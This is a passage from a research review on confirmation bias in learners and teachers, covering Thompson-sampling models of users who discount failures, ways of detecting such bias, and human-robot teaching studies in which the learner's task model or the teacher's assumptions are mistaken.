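Each option succeeds with a fixed probability that the user doesn't know. She represents her belief about each probability with a Beta distribution, whose parameters α and β work like counts of past successes and failures. Her expected success rate for an option is therefore α/(α + β). In each round, she draws one value at random from each option's distribution and picks the option with the highest draw, a method known as Thompson sampling. She then adds one to that option's α if she perceives a success, or to its β if she perceives a failure.

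Her perception depends on what she expects. She always sees a success as a success. When an outcome falls short of her expectation, her perception of it lies, on average, at least a fraction γ of the way back towards the expectation. As she approaches certainty, failures almost stop registering:

P(she perceives a failure | the option failed) ≤ C × (1 − expected success rate)^p, with p > 1

With C = 1 and p = 2, she registers at most 25% of failures when she expects a 50% success rate, and at most 1% when she expects a 90% success rate. In Rabin and Schrag's model, q stays the same however confident the believer is.

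Biechy and colleagues proved that such a user has a nonzero probability of picking an inferior option forever. In the proof, a user picks the option n times and perceives a success each time. Her remaining doubt about it is then β/(α + β + n), which shrinks like 1/n.

She could still escape if she registered a failure, but the probability of that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p. She could also escape if another option won the draw, but the probability of that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^b, where b is the smallest β in her starting beliefs about the other options. If p and b are both above 1, the chances of escape add up to a finite total over all future rounds, just as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never reaches 1.65. That leaves some chance that she never escapes. If either exponent were 1, the total could grow without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on does, and the argument would fail.

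The theorem's condition on b excludes some ordinary users, such as someone who starts out thinking that every success rate is equally likely for the other options (b = 1). In simulations, the trap began to fail at about b = 1, because such a user occasionally draws a number close to 1 for an option she has not tried.

Biechy and colleagues simulated a user choosing among four options that succeeded 80%, 60%, 50% and 30% of the time. At the start, she believed that the 50% option succeeded 67% of the time and that each of the others succeeded 25% of the time. They measured her regret by adding up, over the rounds, the gap between the best option's success rate and that of the option she picked. By round 1,000, biased users had 17 times the regret of unbiased users with the same starting beliefs. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user was stuck on the 50% option and had come to expect it to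 succeed almost every time.

The ratio of 17 depends on the misleading start and the number of rounds. Biased users' regret grows steadily by about 0.3 per round, while unbiased users' regret grows more and more slowly, so a longer simulation would give a larger ratio.

### Why choices alone can hide a bias

The second theorem concerns a simpler distortion that doesn't depend on the user's expectations. The user perceives a success with probability u when the option succeeded and with probability v when it failed. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only her choices cannot distinguish her from an unbiased user in a different world.

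In one of the paper's examples, u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, so an option that succeeds 60% of the time looks successful to the biased user in 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 51% of rounds. An unbiased user would see the same rate in a world where that option really does succeed 51% of the time. The other three options succeed 20%, 35% and 50% of the time in the biased user's world, and 27%, 36% and 45% in the unbiased user's.

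Both users start with the same beliefs, so they have the same chance of picking any given option in the first round. Whichever option they pick, they have the same chance of perceiving a success. If their choices and perceived outcomes match, they then hold the same beliefs and have the same chance of making any given choice in the next round. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so any sequence of choices is as likely for one user as for the other, however long they continue.

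An observer who initially gave a 50% chance that the user was biased would therefore still give 50% after any number of rounds. Biechy and colleagues trained classifiers on up to 800 rounds of simulated choices, and these were right 50% of the time, as was their estimate of the best possible decision rule. Both scores had to be 50% if the theorem and the code were correct, so they add no evidence about people.

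An observer who sees only the two users' choices can't tell them apart without knowing what world they are in, but seeing the actual outcomes as well would make it possible. In a teaching session, the outcomes are the learner's replies, so a complete log of them would give a researcher information that the teacher's choices alone do not.

The theorem also covers only fixed distortions. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether choices alone can reveal a belief-dependent bias, the kind that produces the trap. They therefore have not shown that any single bias both traps the user and stays hidden from an observer.

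### Making the favoured option fail

An observer who can interfere with the outcomes can detect belief-dependent bias. Suppose the user is confident in one option, and the observer makes it fail m times in a row. An unbiased user adds m to β, so her expected success rate for that option falls towards zero and she stops choosing it. A strongly biased user perceives most or all of the failures as successes, adds them to α and keeps choosing the option. Biechy and colleagues proved that if the user starts out confident enough, the observer can tell which type she is from her next choice after a finite number of failures, with as small an error as the observer wants.

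In the main simulation, the user started out expecting 83% from the option. When the observer forced her to keep picking it, 16 failures were enough to classify users with 95% accuracy. When she chose freely and the observer made the option fail each time she picked it, reaching the same accuracy took 27 rounds. Unbiased users had fewer failures in the free-choice version, averaging 9.6 before they moved on, compared with 16.1 in the forced version. The theorem had guaranteed the result only after 260 failures.

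The biased users in that simulation were extreme. With the value of C it used, they would have registered about 1 failure in 3,600 at the start. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that users registered 1 in 9, the forced version needed 24 rounds to reach the target, and the free-choice version did not reach it within 600. A person who notices one failure in nine is still very biased, so the range of 16 to 27 rounds is a poor guide to milder cases.

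The method can also fail completely for fixed distortions. If the user overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), she and her unbiased counterpart both recognize the imposed failures as failures, so their choices remain indistinguishable. If she sometimes mistakes failures for successes, imposed failures make their choices distinguishable, but Biechy and colleagues did not calculate how quickly. They also warn that 16 failures in a row would frustrate real users or drive them away. They call for a strict ban on fabricating outcomes and say that safe tests need users' consent, low stakes and verifiable counter-evidence.

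### A language model as observer and as user

In an appendix, Biechy and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in both roles. As an observer given only the users' choices, it classified between 49% and 51% of users correctly. When the prompt also listed the imposed failures, accuracy rose to 68% for forced choices and 55% for free ones. The model's confidence scores were more informative than its yes-or-no answers. At best, a randomly picked biased user received a higher score than a randomly picked unbiased one 92% of the time. The model could therefore often rank users correctly, but it used the wrong cutoff to classify them.

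For the other role, the researchers gave the model an invented track record to set its confidence in an option, told it that the option had failed, and asked it to report the outcome. The model reported more failures as successes when its confidence was higher, up to 35% of failures when it expected the option to succeed 83% of the time. It reported every real success correctly.

This supports only part of Biechy and colleagues' definition of confirmation bias, though they describe it as close agreement. The trap theorem depends on the limit on how many failures register. With their fitted values (C = 36 and p = 1.17), that limit has no effect until confidence passes about 95%, the highest level they tested.

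### What people do with outcomes that contradict them

The paper reports no human data, so evidence that people distort outcomes in this way must come from other studies. In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017) had people choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. They fitted a model in which each outcome changes a person's estimate of an option by a fraction of the surprise. This fraction, called the learning rate, could differ between pleasant and unpleasant surprises.

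In the first experiment, 20 people saw only the result of the option they chose, and they learned more from pleasant surprises than from unpleasant ones. This could have been simple optimism. Another 20 people also saw what the rejected option would have paid, and for that option they learned more from unpleasant surprises. For both options, people learned more from outcomes that made their choice look right. A model with one learning rate for confirming outcomes and another for contradicting ones fitted the second group better than a model with separate rates for pleasant and unpleasant surprises on each option.

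A habit of repeating earlier choices can produce the same pattern. In *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, Sugawara and Katahira (2021) simulated people who learned equally from all outcomes but tended to repeat their choices. Fitting the usual model to the simulated choices wrongly produced biased learning rates. They also ran the task online with 143 people in each version. The bias remained when they allowed only for repetition of the most recent choice, but disappeared when they allowed for repetition of choices from several rounds back. They reanalysed two open datasets in which other researchers had reported the bias, and it remained in one of them. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, cite a more recent meta-analysis that found both biased learning and plain repetition.

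Even where the bias is real, its usual size would not create the trap. According to *Navigating Uncertainty*, earlier studies put the learning rate for negative outcomes at about 30% of the rate for positive ones. With that ratio, a person's estimate of an option that succeeds half the time settles at around 1/1.3, or 77%, which is too high but short of certainty. She would rate an option that succeeds 80% of the time at about 93%, so the better option would still look better once she had tried it often enough. To be trapped as the theorem describes, she would have to register fewer and fewer failures as her confidence grew.

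*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the biased learning rates appeared only when people chose freely. The forced version of the test, in which an observer makes a person keep picking an option, may therefore suppress the bias it is meant to reveal. The free-choice version avoids this problem, but it was the first to stop working as the simulated bias weakened.

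*Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* (Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that expectations distort outcomes. The researchers showed 111 people ratings of a painful heat stimulus, supposedly from earlier participants, then applied the heat and asked how much it hurt. The ratings were random, but high ones made people both expect and report more pain, and people learned less from experiences that contradicted the ratings. The same happened when people judged another person's pain or the effort of a mental task. The influence on reported experience weakened modestly over three days of testing but remained substantial. This supports the idea that beliefs can persist by changing what people perceive, although the weakening means the study doesn't show a permanent effect.

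### Questions that cannot go wrong

A learner that asks its own questions can get into a similar loop even if it hears every answer correctly. Suppose it is deciding whether Bin 1 accepts "red only" or "red or green", and it considers "red only" very slightly more likely. It keeps asking about red cards, and the teacher says each time that the card may go in Bin 1. She would say so under either rule, so a learner that updates correctly learns nothing about which rule is right.

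The loop becomes self-confirming if the learner treats those answers as evidence. If it assumes that a wrong rule would fail half of its tests, it doubles the odds of "red only" with every yes and is about 97% sure of it after five. People seem prone to this error. Rabin and Schrag conclude from the psychological literature that people don't fully appreciate how little they learn from "soft" questions, whose answer is likely to be yes whether or not the hypothesis is true.

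A question about the leading hypothesis is still informative if a yes is more likely under that hypothesis than under a serious rival. If the rival were "red diamonds only", one question about a red oval would decide between them. Asking about cases that fit the leading hypothesis can therefore test it against any rival that excludes some of those cases, but not against a broader one that includes them all, as in Wason's number task.

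People who choose what to sample can get stuck in the same way. *The road not taken* describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues with two equally good options. People had seen one of them more often at the start and wrongly believed it was better. When both options paid off 25% of the time, people sampled them fairly evenly and lost the false impression. When both paid off 75% of the time, people tended to stay with their favourite, and the impression lasted for the whole task. A later study, *On the role of exploitation and exploration strategies*, gave people a period to explore with no rewards at stake. The false preference shrank somewhat afterwards but did not disappear.

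## Robot experiments with a mismatch built into the learner

Roboticists have tested some of this theory by building a known gap into a learner's task model and letting people teach the learner. Because the researchers chose the gap, they could check whether it caused a wrong conclusion.

### A preference the robot cannot represent

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot arm that carries a cup while a person pushes the arm to correct its path. In the main example, the person pushes the arm away because she wants it to stay farther from her body. The robot does not measure its distance from people. Her push also brings the cup closer to the table, a distance the robot does measure, so it wrongly learns to carry the cup lower.

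The robot describes each path by features, such as the cup's distance from the table, and multiplies each feature by a weight for how much the person cares about it. The sum is the path's cost. The robot assumes that a choice becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises:

P(choice | weights) ∝ e^(−β × cost)

β sets how strictly the robot expects her to avoid costly choices. If β is 3, the robot expects her to pick an option that costs one unit more than the best one about 5% as often as the best one. If β is 0.1, it expects her to pick that option about 90% as often, and if β is 0, it expects her to choose at random. Designers usually fix β in advance, and the robot can then become sure of whichever hypothesis fits least badly, as with rules X and Y.

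Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the weights. To see why this helps, suppose the robot considers only two objectives, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop. There are three possible paths:

| Path | Cost if she cares about the table | Cost if she cares about the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

She actually wants the cup away from her body, so she demonstrates path 3, the worst path under both objectives. With β fixed at 3, path 3 has a probability of 0.2% if she cares about the table and 0.01% if she cares about the laptop. The first probability is about 20 times the second, so a robot that starts at even odds ends up assigning a 95% probability to her caring about the table.

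If the robot instead gives β = 0 and β = 3 equal prior probability, it ends up 99.6% sure that β is 0, because under β = 0 path 3 has a probability of one third whatever she cares about. Its confidence in the table objective barely changes, ending at 50.2%.

This calculation is too slow for a robot that must respond while someone is pushing it, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from effort instead. The robot measures how much a push changed a feature it represents, then works out the smallest push that would have had the same effect. The estimate is

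β = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where u is the torque she applied, u* is the smallest torque that would have been enough, and k is the number of dimensions in which she can push. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup is an inefficient way to lower it, so it gives a low β. The robot compares this value with values from earlier corrections whose purpose the researchers knew. The less likely it is that the push concerned a feature the robot represents, the less the robot changes its weights.

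Bobu and colleagues collected those earlier corrections by asking 12 people to adjust the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The robot didn't learn during these trials. The researchers then recomputed β with different features removed from the robot's model, to analyse the same push with and without the feature it was meant to change. The estimates were significantly higher when the model included the feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot with a fixed β would have learned something false from those pushes.

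In the main user study, 12 people taught both a robot with a fixed β and one that estimated β. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, it lacked the feature that people were trying to correct. The researchers measured regret, which here means the difference in features between the robot's path and the path they had asked people to teach.

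Estimating β significantly reduced regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when the robot had the feature (p = 0.9991). People also reported less unintended learning by the robot when it estimated β. They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since ignoring a correction does not teach the robot what the person meant.

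The study was small and tested two kinds of correction that were already in the labelled data, so it doesn't show that the method would recognise a new kind of preference. It measured task error and people's impressions, but not calibration. The robot kept a single best estimate of the weights, with no confidence level to compare with its accuracy.

### When a wrong hypothesis fits well

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, applied the idea to full demonstrations. The robot had time for the complete calculation here, so it kept a posterior over 19 sets of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot represented three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table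 and distance from the laptop.

When people tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right objective with a high β. Two people came too close to the laptop, which lowered the β estimated from all 12 demonstrations to about 1, compared with 100 for one of the best demonstrations, but the robot still identified the right objective. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot could not represent, it spread its posterior over all the objectives at the lowest values of β, as the researchers wanted.

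The method failed when people started from a different position, because some of the paths that avoided their bodies now also stayed well away from the laptop. From one such demonstration, the robot inferred with a high β that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other people ignored the laptop, and their paths correctly gave low values of β.

In the three-path example, suppose protecting her body now leads the person to path 1, which is also the best path for the table. After five such demonstrations, the robot would assign a 99.5% probability to her caring about the table, even though its model allowed for β = 0.

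A wrong hypothesis can explain the feedback well enough for the robot to treat the remaining errors as noise. Bobu and colleagues describe this as perhaps the biggest limitation of their work. Giving the robot more hypotheses makes the problem more likely, because one of them will often fit a single demonstration. They suggest collecting more varied demonstrations, which are harder for one wrong hypothesis to explain.

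A low β may also mean that the robot has the wrong model of how people act on their objectives, rather than that the person's objective is missing. In another test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, an objective the robot did represent. The robot's formula added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table height immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, and one person's demonstration was not enough for the robot to identify her objective with confidence. The demonstrations from all 12 people together were enough. Adding a feature would not have solved this problem, because people's idea of a good demonstration differed from the robot's formula.

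Bobu and colleagues did not compare the robot's probabilities in these tests with how often it was right. Its confidence usually fell when an objective was missing, but the results don't show whether it fell by the right amount.

### Showing the teacher what the learner expects

The teacher may also be able to notice the mismatch if the learner gives her feedback. Huang and colleagues, whose simulated teachers overestimated learners that gave no replies, built three kinds of mismatch into learners that sorted objects into bins. The first learner started with a strong prior for the wrong rule but could still learn the task. The other two could never learn it. The second ignored one of the objects' three features, and the third learned separate weights for each bin, so it could not learn a general rule such as matching an object's shape to the bin's.

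When the teacher picked up an object, the learner indicated which bin it expected her to use, moving faster when it was more confident. In simulations, these replies improved teaching only when the learner had the wrong prior, but they made teachers' estimates of its performance more accurate under most of the mismatches. The simulated teachers who did best considered several possible learners, always including the real one, which a human teacher may not think to consider.

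Huang and colleagues then had 87 people teach a virtual learner online. Objects in an inner ring went in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring went in the bin with the same shape. Some people taught a learner that strongly expected every object to go in the nearest bin. Others taught one that could not represent shape, or one that had no initial preference between rules. Each person taught the task first without replies and then with them.

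Replies improved the performance of the learner with the wrong prior. People could see that it was having trouble with the outer ring and gave it more examples from there. People who taught the learner without shape did the same, and kept teaching for longer before they realised that it couldn't learn the rule. That learner's performance fell, but people's estimates of what it had learned about the outer ring became more accurate. Replies also improved people's estimates for the learner with no initial preference, but didn't change its performance.

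Because the order was fixed, practice could explain some of the improvement, although practice alone would not easily explain why one learner got worse. Huang and colleagues chose this order because seeing the replies first would have taught people how the learner worked.

Another experiment tested a physical robot with 17 students, using only the learner with the wrong prior. The robot turned its head towards the bin it expected, and nobody told the students what this meant. Nine students worked out that the movement showed the robot's belief, and the robot's replies improved their teaching. The others thought the robot was watching the object or acknowledging what it had seen, and their teaching didn't improve. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the turn varied, so it did not convey the robot's confidence.

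Huang and colleagues measured how far teachers misjudged the learner. They rescaled the teachers' ratings of its understanding to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted its actual performance. This resembles the overconfidence measure, but a rating of understanding is not a stated probability. Huang and colleagues did not measure how well calibrated the learner's own beliefs were.

### Teachers who misunderstand the task

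A person may want something the robot can represent but be wrong about what her actions will do. Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (2026), used a randomised trial with 211 people to test how such mistakes affect feedback. Participants helped a cartoon elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. They never saw the elf move, so they couldn't discover whether what they had read was true.

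Everyone gave three kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. People who had read that the ground was slippery gave feedback about one standard deviation closer to the cautious routes. The effect did not differ significantly between the three kinds, so switching from one to another probably wouldn't remove it.

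People's ratings of the risk of slipping accounted for roughly 56% of the effect in the version of the game with pictures of grass and roughly 33% in the version with pictures of ice. These percentages are less certain than the overall effect, because the researchers randomised what people read but not what they came to believe. Some people may also have followed hints in the text, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground rather than recommending a route.

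Most methods for learning from human feedback assume that the person knows how the world works. Shaheen and colleagues argue that if she is mistaken, her mistake distorts such a learner's estimate of what she wants. They computed routes for the game using a penalty of 1 point for each step and 100 points for falling into a hole. A slippery tile beside a hole had a one-in-three chance of causing a fall. Someone who believes this expects to lose about 33 points by stepping on such a tile, so she would take a six-step detour to avoid it.

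If the ground is stable and the learner assumes that she knows it, those six steps appear to gain her nothing. The learner has to treat the detour as a mistake or infer that she dislikes being near holes even when it is safe. Estimating β does not solve this. If a dislike of holes is among the learner's hypotheses, it explains her detours well and β stays high. If it isn't, β falls, but a lower β doesn't identify her belief about the ground as the cause.

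Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner, so they could not measure task error or calibration. They cite a 2020 study by Gong and Zhang in which a learner that ignored a person's false beliefs could infer the opposite of that person's preferences.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports tests with simulated people who underestimated how often they would move in an unintended direction. The learner assumed that they understood the task and chose well, apart from some noise. Its errors in inferring their preferences were small when the false belief barely changed their behaviour, and grew as their behaviour diverged from what the learner expected. The same was true of simulated people who gave too little weight to later rewards. The tests did not measure calibration.

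### Preferences the teacher neglects

A teacher can pay too little attention to a feature even when it is on the robot's list. In an example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry coffee. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to control that distance.

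Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which represents how much attention the feature received. Only the product of a feature's β and its weight affects the probability of a demonstration. An important feature that gets no attention therefore looks the same in the demonstrations as an unimportant one, and the robot has to ask which it is.

The robot first looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. To judge what counts as wide, it uses simulated demonstrations in which the relevant features are known. A language model removes features unlikely to be relevant. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation and in a user study with a physical robot, these targeted requests significantly improved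 the robot's estimates of people's preferences.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the same diagnosis to change the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. The robot keeps what it learned about well-taught features and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. For neglected features, it discards its conclusions and starts again with a flat prior. It then asks the person to choose between two paths that differ in a neglected feature, and tells her which feature to focus on. A standard learner would keep its misleading conclusions and use its first questions to correct them.

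In simulation, the revised prior performed up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the revised prior and the explanations each improved the robot's estimates of people's preferences, and using both worked better than using either alone.

When it gives explanations, the robot also assumes that each answer depends only on the features it has named. If it asks a person to focus on the path's distance from her body and she rejects the path because the cup tips over, the robot will wrongly attribute the rejection to distance. The simulated people followed the instruction perfectly, so the simulations could not show how much this error would impair learning.

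Discarding unsupported conclusions should make the robot less overconfident, but the main results of both papers concern how accurately it recovers people's preferences, not whether its confidence matches that accuracy. Both methods also work only if the neglected feature is on the robot's list.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, Feature Expansive Reward Learning, for features that the learner lacks altogether. The person moves the robot from places where the new feature is strong to places where it is weak, such as from above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns the feature from a few such movements. The 2026 paper proposes that people could also express preferences about their surroundings by using the objects themselves, which would be less ambiguous than pushing the robot.

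### Measuring a robot's confidence

Several recent studies examine how a robot's confidence relates to its accuracy, but they don't test what happens when a person teaches a learner that has the wrong task model. They also use "calibration" in different ways. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which studies robot models that act on images and written commands, uses the usual definition.

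*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) mainly measures whether robots succeed less often on tasks where they are more uncertain, including when researchers reword the commands. It uses a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a robot reports 90%, 95% and 99% confidence on three tasks and succeeds 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The rank correlation between confidence and success is perfect, even though the robot is overconfident by about 75 percentage points on average.

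*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found a real case of this in a model that predicts a robot's movements. When the model predicted 100 steps ahead, its errors were 10.5 times as large as its stated uncertainty implied, compared with 2.1 times for a single step. Only 8% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the 100-step predictions, while 68% would have if the model were calibrated and its errors normally distributed. Yet greater uncertainty went with larger errors for 44 of the 45 quantities the model predicted. A learner could still use such uncertainty estimates to decide what to ask about first, but a teacher who took their size literally would stop teaching too early.

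## Experiments on what human teachers assume and which examples they choose

In the robot experiments, researchers knew what was wrong with the learner because they had built the fault in. But they have to infer a human teacher's expectations from which learners she teaches well, which examples she picks and what she says about the learner.

### Training artificial dogs

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared how well people taught several kinds of artificial dog. The researchers reasoned that people would teach best when the dog learned the way they expected.

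The dog moves along a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end, starting on the tile next to home. After each step, the teacher sets a slider between −1 (punishment) and +1 (reward) or does nothing. She has 40 steps to make the dog prefer going right from every tile. A dog that goes straight home never visits the other tiles, so she first has to teach it to move away from home, then reverse that teaching once it reaches the far end.

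Four of the five kinds of dog were Q-learners. A Q-learner stores a value for each action on each tile, which estimates the present and future reward that will follow. After each step, it updates the value of the action it took:

new value = 0.1 × old value + 0.9 × (reward + γ × best value on the next tile)

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. A dog with γ = 0 learns only from the reward it has just received, while a dog with γ = 0.9 also gives a lot of weight to the rewards it expects later.

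The fifth kind, the action-signalling dog, takes a reward to mean that the step was correct and a punishment to mean that it was wrong. Ho and colleagues proposed in 2019 that teachers assume learners interpret feedback this way. In their experiment, people struggled to teach ordinary Q-learners, which often kept earning rewards in a loop and never finished the task.

Chuang and colleagues proved that an ideal teacher can teach all five dogs equally fast if the dogs start with the same preferences. A program that approximated this teacher always succeeded, taking 11 steps on average. The 305 people in the analysis each taught three dogs of one kind. An on-screen "brain scanner" showed them the dog's current values and planned actions.

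| Dog | Successful sessions | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56% | 18.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51% | 18.9 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42% | 18.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28% | 17.2 |
| Action-signalling | 35% | 17.6 |
| Any dog, program as teacher | 100% | 11 |

The kind of dog significantly affected how often people succeeded (χ²(4) = 24.35, p < 0.001), but not how many steps they took when they succeeded. People succeeded significantly more often with the γ = 0 dog than with the γ = 0.9 dog or the action-signalling dog. Chuang and colleagues concluded that people expect short-sighted learners. The result for the action-signalling dog contradicted Ho and colleagues' finding that an action-signalling learner was much easier to teach than a Q-learner. However, Ho and colleagues had used a different task and only one setting of the Q-learner.

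The update formula shows how a far-sighted dog can surprise its teacher. Suppose the dog steps onto a tile where its best action has a value of 1.5, and the teacher gives it the maximum punishment, −1. With γ = 0.9, the term in brackets is −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = +0.35, so the dog still treats the punished step as worthwhile. With γ = 0, the term is −1. A teacher who expects the punishment to discourage the step is therefore right about the γ = 0 dog but wrong about the γ = 0.9 dog.

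But people's success does not reliably show what they expected, because some dogs learn better than others from poor teaching. Suppose the teacher has twice given the full reward for stepping left from a tile, and now wants the dog to step right. A single full punishment is enough for the γ = 0 dog, since it lowers the value of stepping left from 0.99 to −0.80, and the value of stepping right is still zero. The action-signalling dog needs two full punishments to become indifferent and a third to prefer going right. The ideal teacher avoids this problem by using very small rewards on the way out. People who use the slider at full strength will therefore do better with the γ = 0 dog, whatever kind of dog they expect, and Chuang and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected.

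An earlier preprint of the same title (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported a larger version of the experiment, with 749 people in the analysis. About half of them could preview how each slider position would change the dog's values before choosing one. The preview did not significantly raise their success rate (p = 0.42), though those who succeeded needed slightly fewer steps (p < 0.05). So part of the difficulty may have been planning the detour away from home, which a one-step preview does not solve.

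The 2021 paper almost certainly reports the same people as the preprint, because its success rates exactly fit the sizes of the preprint's preview groups. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence. The preprint excluded dogs that finished in fewer than 11 steps, on the grounds that their teachers had probably been lucky. This exclusion probably explains why the preprint's best success rate was 51% rather than 56%.

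People adapted to the dog as it learned. For each person, Chuang and colleagues simulated 1,000 dogs that received that person's feedback for each action on each tile, but in a shuffled order. None of the simulated dogs learned the task.

### Choosing photographs for an object recogniser

Unlike the dogs' teachers, who could only react to what the dog did, the people studied in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020) chose their own examples. The researchers recruited 100 people online, few of whom knew much about machine learning, to train an object recogniser with their phones. Participants each picked three similar products, such as three cereals, and took 30 photos of each product. They then tested the recogniser on 15 new photos, retrained it from scratch and tested it again. The researchers asked for a recogniser that would work "anywhere,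 anytime, for anyone" and offered a bonus for achieving this.

Nearly everyone included clear, typical views. The logo or label appeared in photos by 98 of the 100 people, and in 85% of each person's photos on average. This is sensible, because the label usually distinguishes one cereal from another. But many people seemed to think the machine would read the words on the label, when it was only learning to tell images apart.

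Most people also understood that the recogniser needed variety. In the first round of training, 77 people varied the distance, viewpoint, background or lighting, and 11 varied all four. The other 23 took nearly identical photos, and five of them said that consistency was important. They misunderstood the learner, because a recogniser trained on such similar photos learns little that helps it recognise the object from another angle.

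People tested the recogniser less thoroughly than they trained it. Thirty people didn't vary their test photos at all, and only 21 changed the background, compared with 39 in training. A recogniser will usually pass a test on photos that resemble its training photos, even if it would fail on photos taken in another room. When Hong and colleagues asked what people would do differently next time, 22 said they would change nothing. On their own test photos, these people's recognisers had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.98 out of 1.

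This resembles a positive test strategy, but it could have simpler causes. People took only 15 test photos, compared with 90 training photos, which left less room for variety, and paid online workers may have wanted to finish quickly.

The second round of training did not correct the problem. The only significant change was that fewer people varied the background. Hong and colleagues suspect that people were trying to raise their scores by making the training photos more like their test photos.

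### Watching a machine learn

Some learners show their progress only through their behaviour. To find out how people interpret that behaviour, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, had 34 people watch learners they could not influence. If the participants had been teaching, their feedback would have changed what they saw.

Participants watched two robots controlled by reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards. One was a cleaning robot that had to remove dirt without breaking vases, and the other was a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. Participants knew the task and the rewards, and saw clips from the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training. After each clip, they estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, and described its goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

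On average, their estimates closely followed the robots' actual progress. They rarely denied that the robots were learning, doing so in only 12 of just under 200 statements about how the robots learned. More often, they credited the robots with too much thought. In 90 statements, they described a robot as choosing actions for their expected results, sometimes by planning a route, while in 49 they described its choices as random or exploratory. The first description is partly correct for the cleaning robot, a Q-learner that usually picks the action with the highest estimated value but does not plan ahead. They mentioned an actual machine-learning mechanism in only eight statements.

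*Grounding Insight*, by three of the same researchers, re-examined these statements and found less flattering judgements. Some people mistook exploration for aimless movement or a failure to learn. Others thought that a robot had lost its knowledge when it repeated a mistake, or that it cared too much about one part of the task. A teacher with such a belief may tell the robot to try something else just as its estimates are improving. The paper does not report how many statements fitted each pattern, so the 12 explicit denials are the best available guide to how common the most extreme misreading was.

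The two papers' findings are compatible. Hilpert and colleagues measured the robots' actual progress by the rewards they collected. People can see this kind of progress but may still miss learning that has not yet changed a robot's behaviour. *Grounding Insight* simulated the cleaning task and found that many of the robot's largest revisions to its values came in the first 2,400 steps, before it began to collect noticeably more reward.

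The paper proposes showing these revisions to the teacher through a signal called Insight. At each step, the program adds the reward the robot received to its estimate of the rewards to follow, then calculates how far this total is from the value the robot expected. Insight is the average size of the last five differences, regardless of whether the results were better or worse than expected. The researchers tested it only in simulation, so they don't know whether teachers would understand it. It could also create a new misunderstanding, because a large revision is not necessarily an improvement. For example, the signal was strongest in the simulation when the robot broke a vase.

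### Comparing what the teacher intended with what the robot learned

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) asked teachers directly what they were trying to teach. They recruited 150 people to teach a virtual robot the concepts it needed for a puzzle. The puzzle pieces came in three colours, three shapes and three sizes, and the robot had to fill a three-by-three grid without repeating a colour, shape or size in any row or column.

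In each of up to 25 rounds, the teacher showed the robot three pieces and wrote down what she meant to teach in at most ten words. The robot never saw her note. It learned the concept "blue" from three blue pieces, for example, and "unique colours" from three pieces of different colours. A language model matched her note to a list of concepts, and a program calculated the mismatch:

mismatch = 1 − (number of learned concepts that she intended / number of concepts learned)

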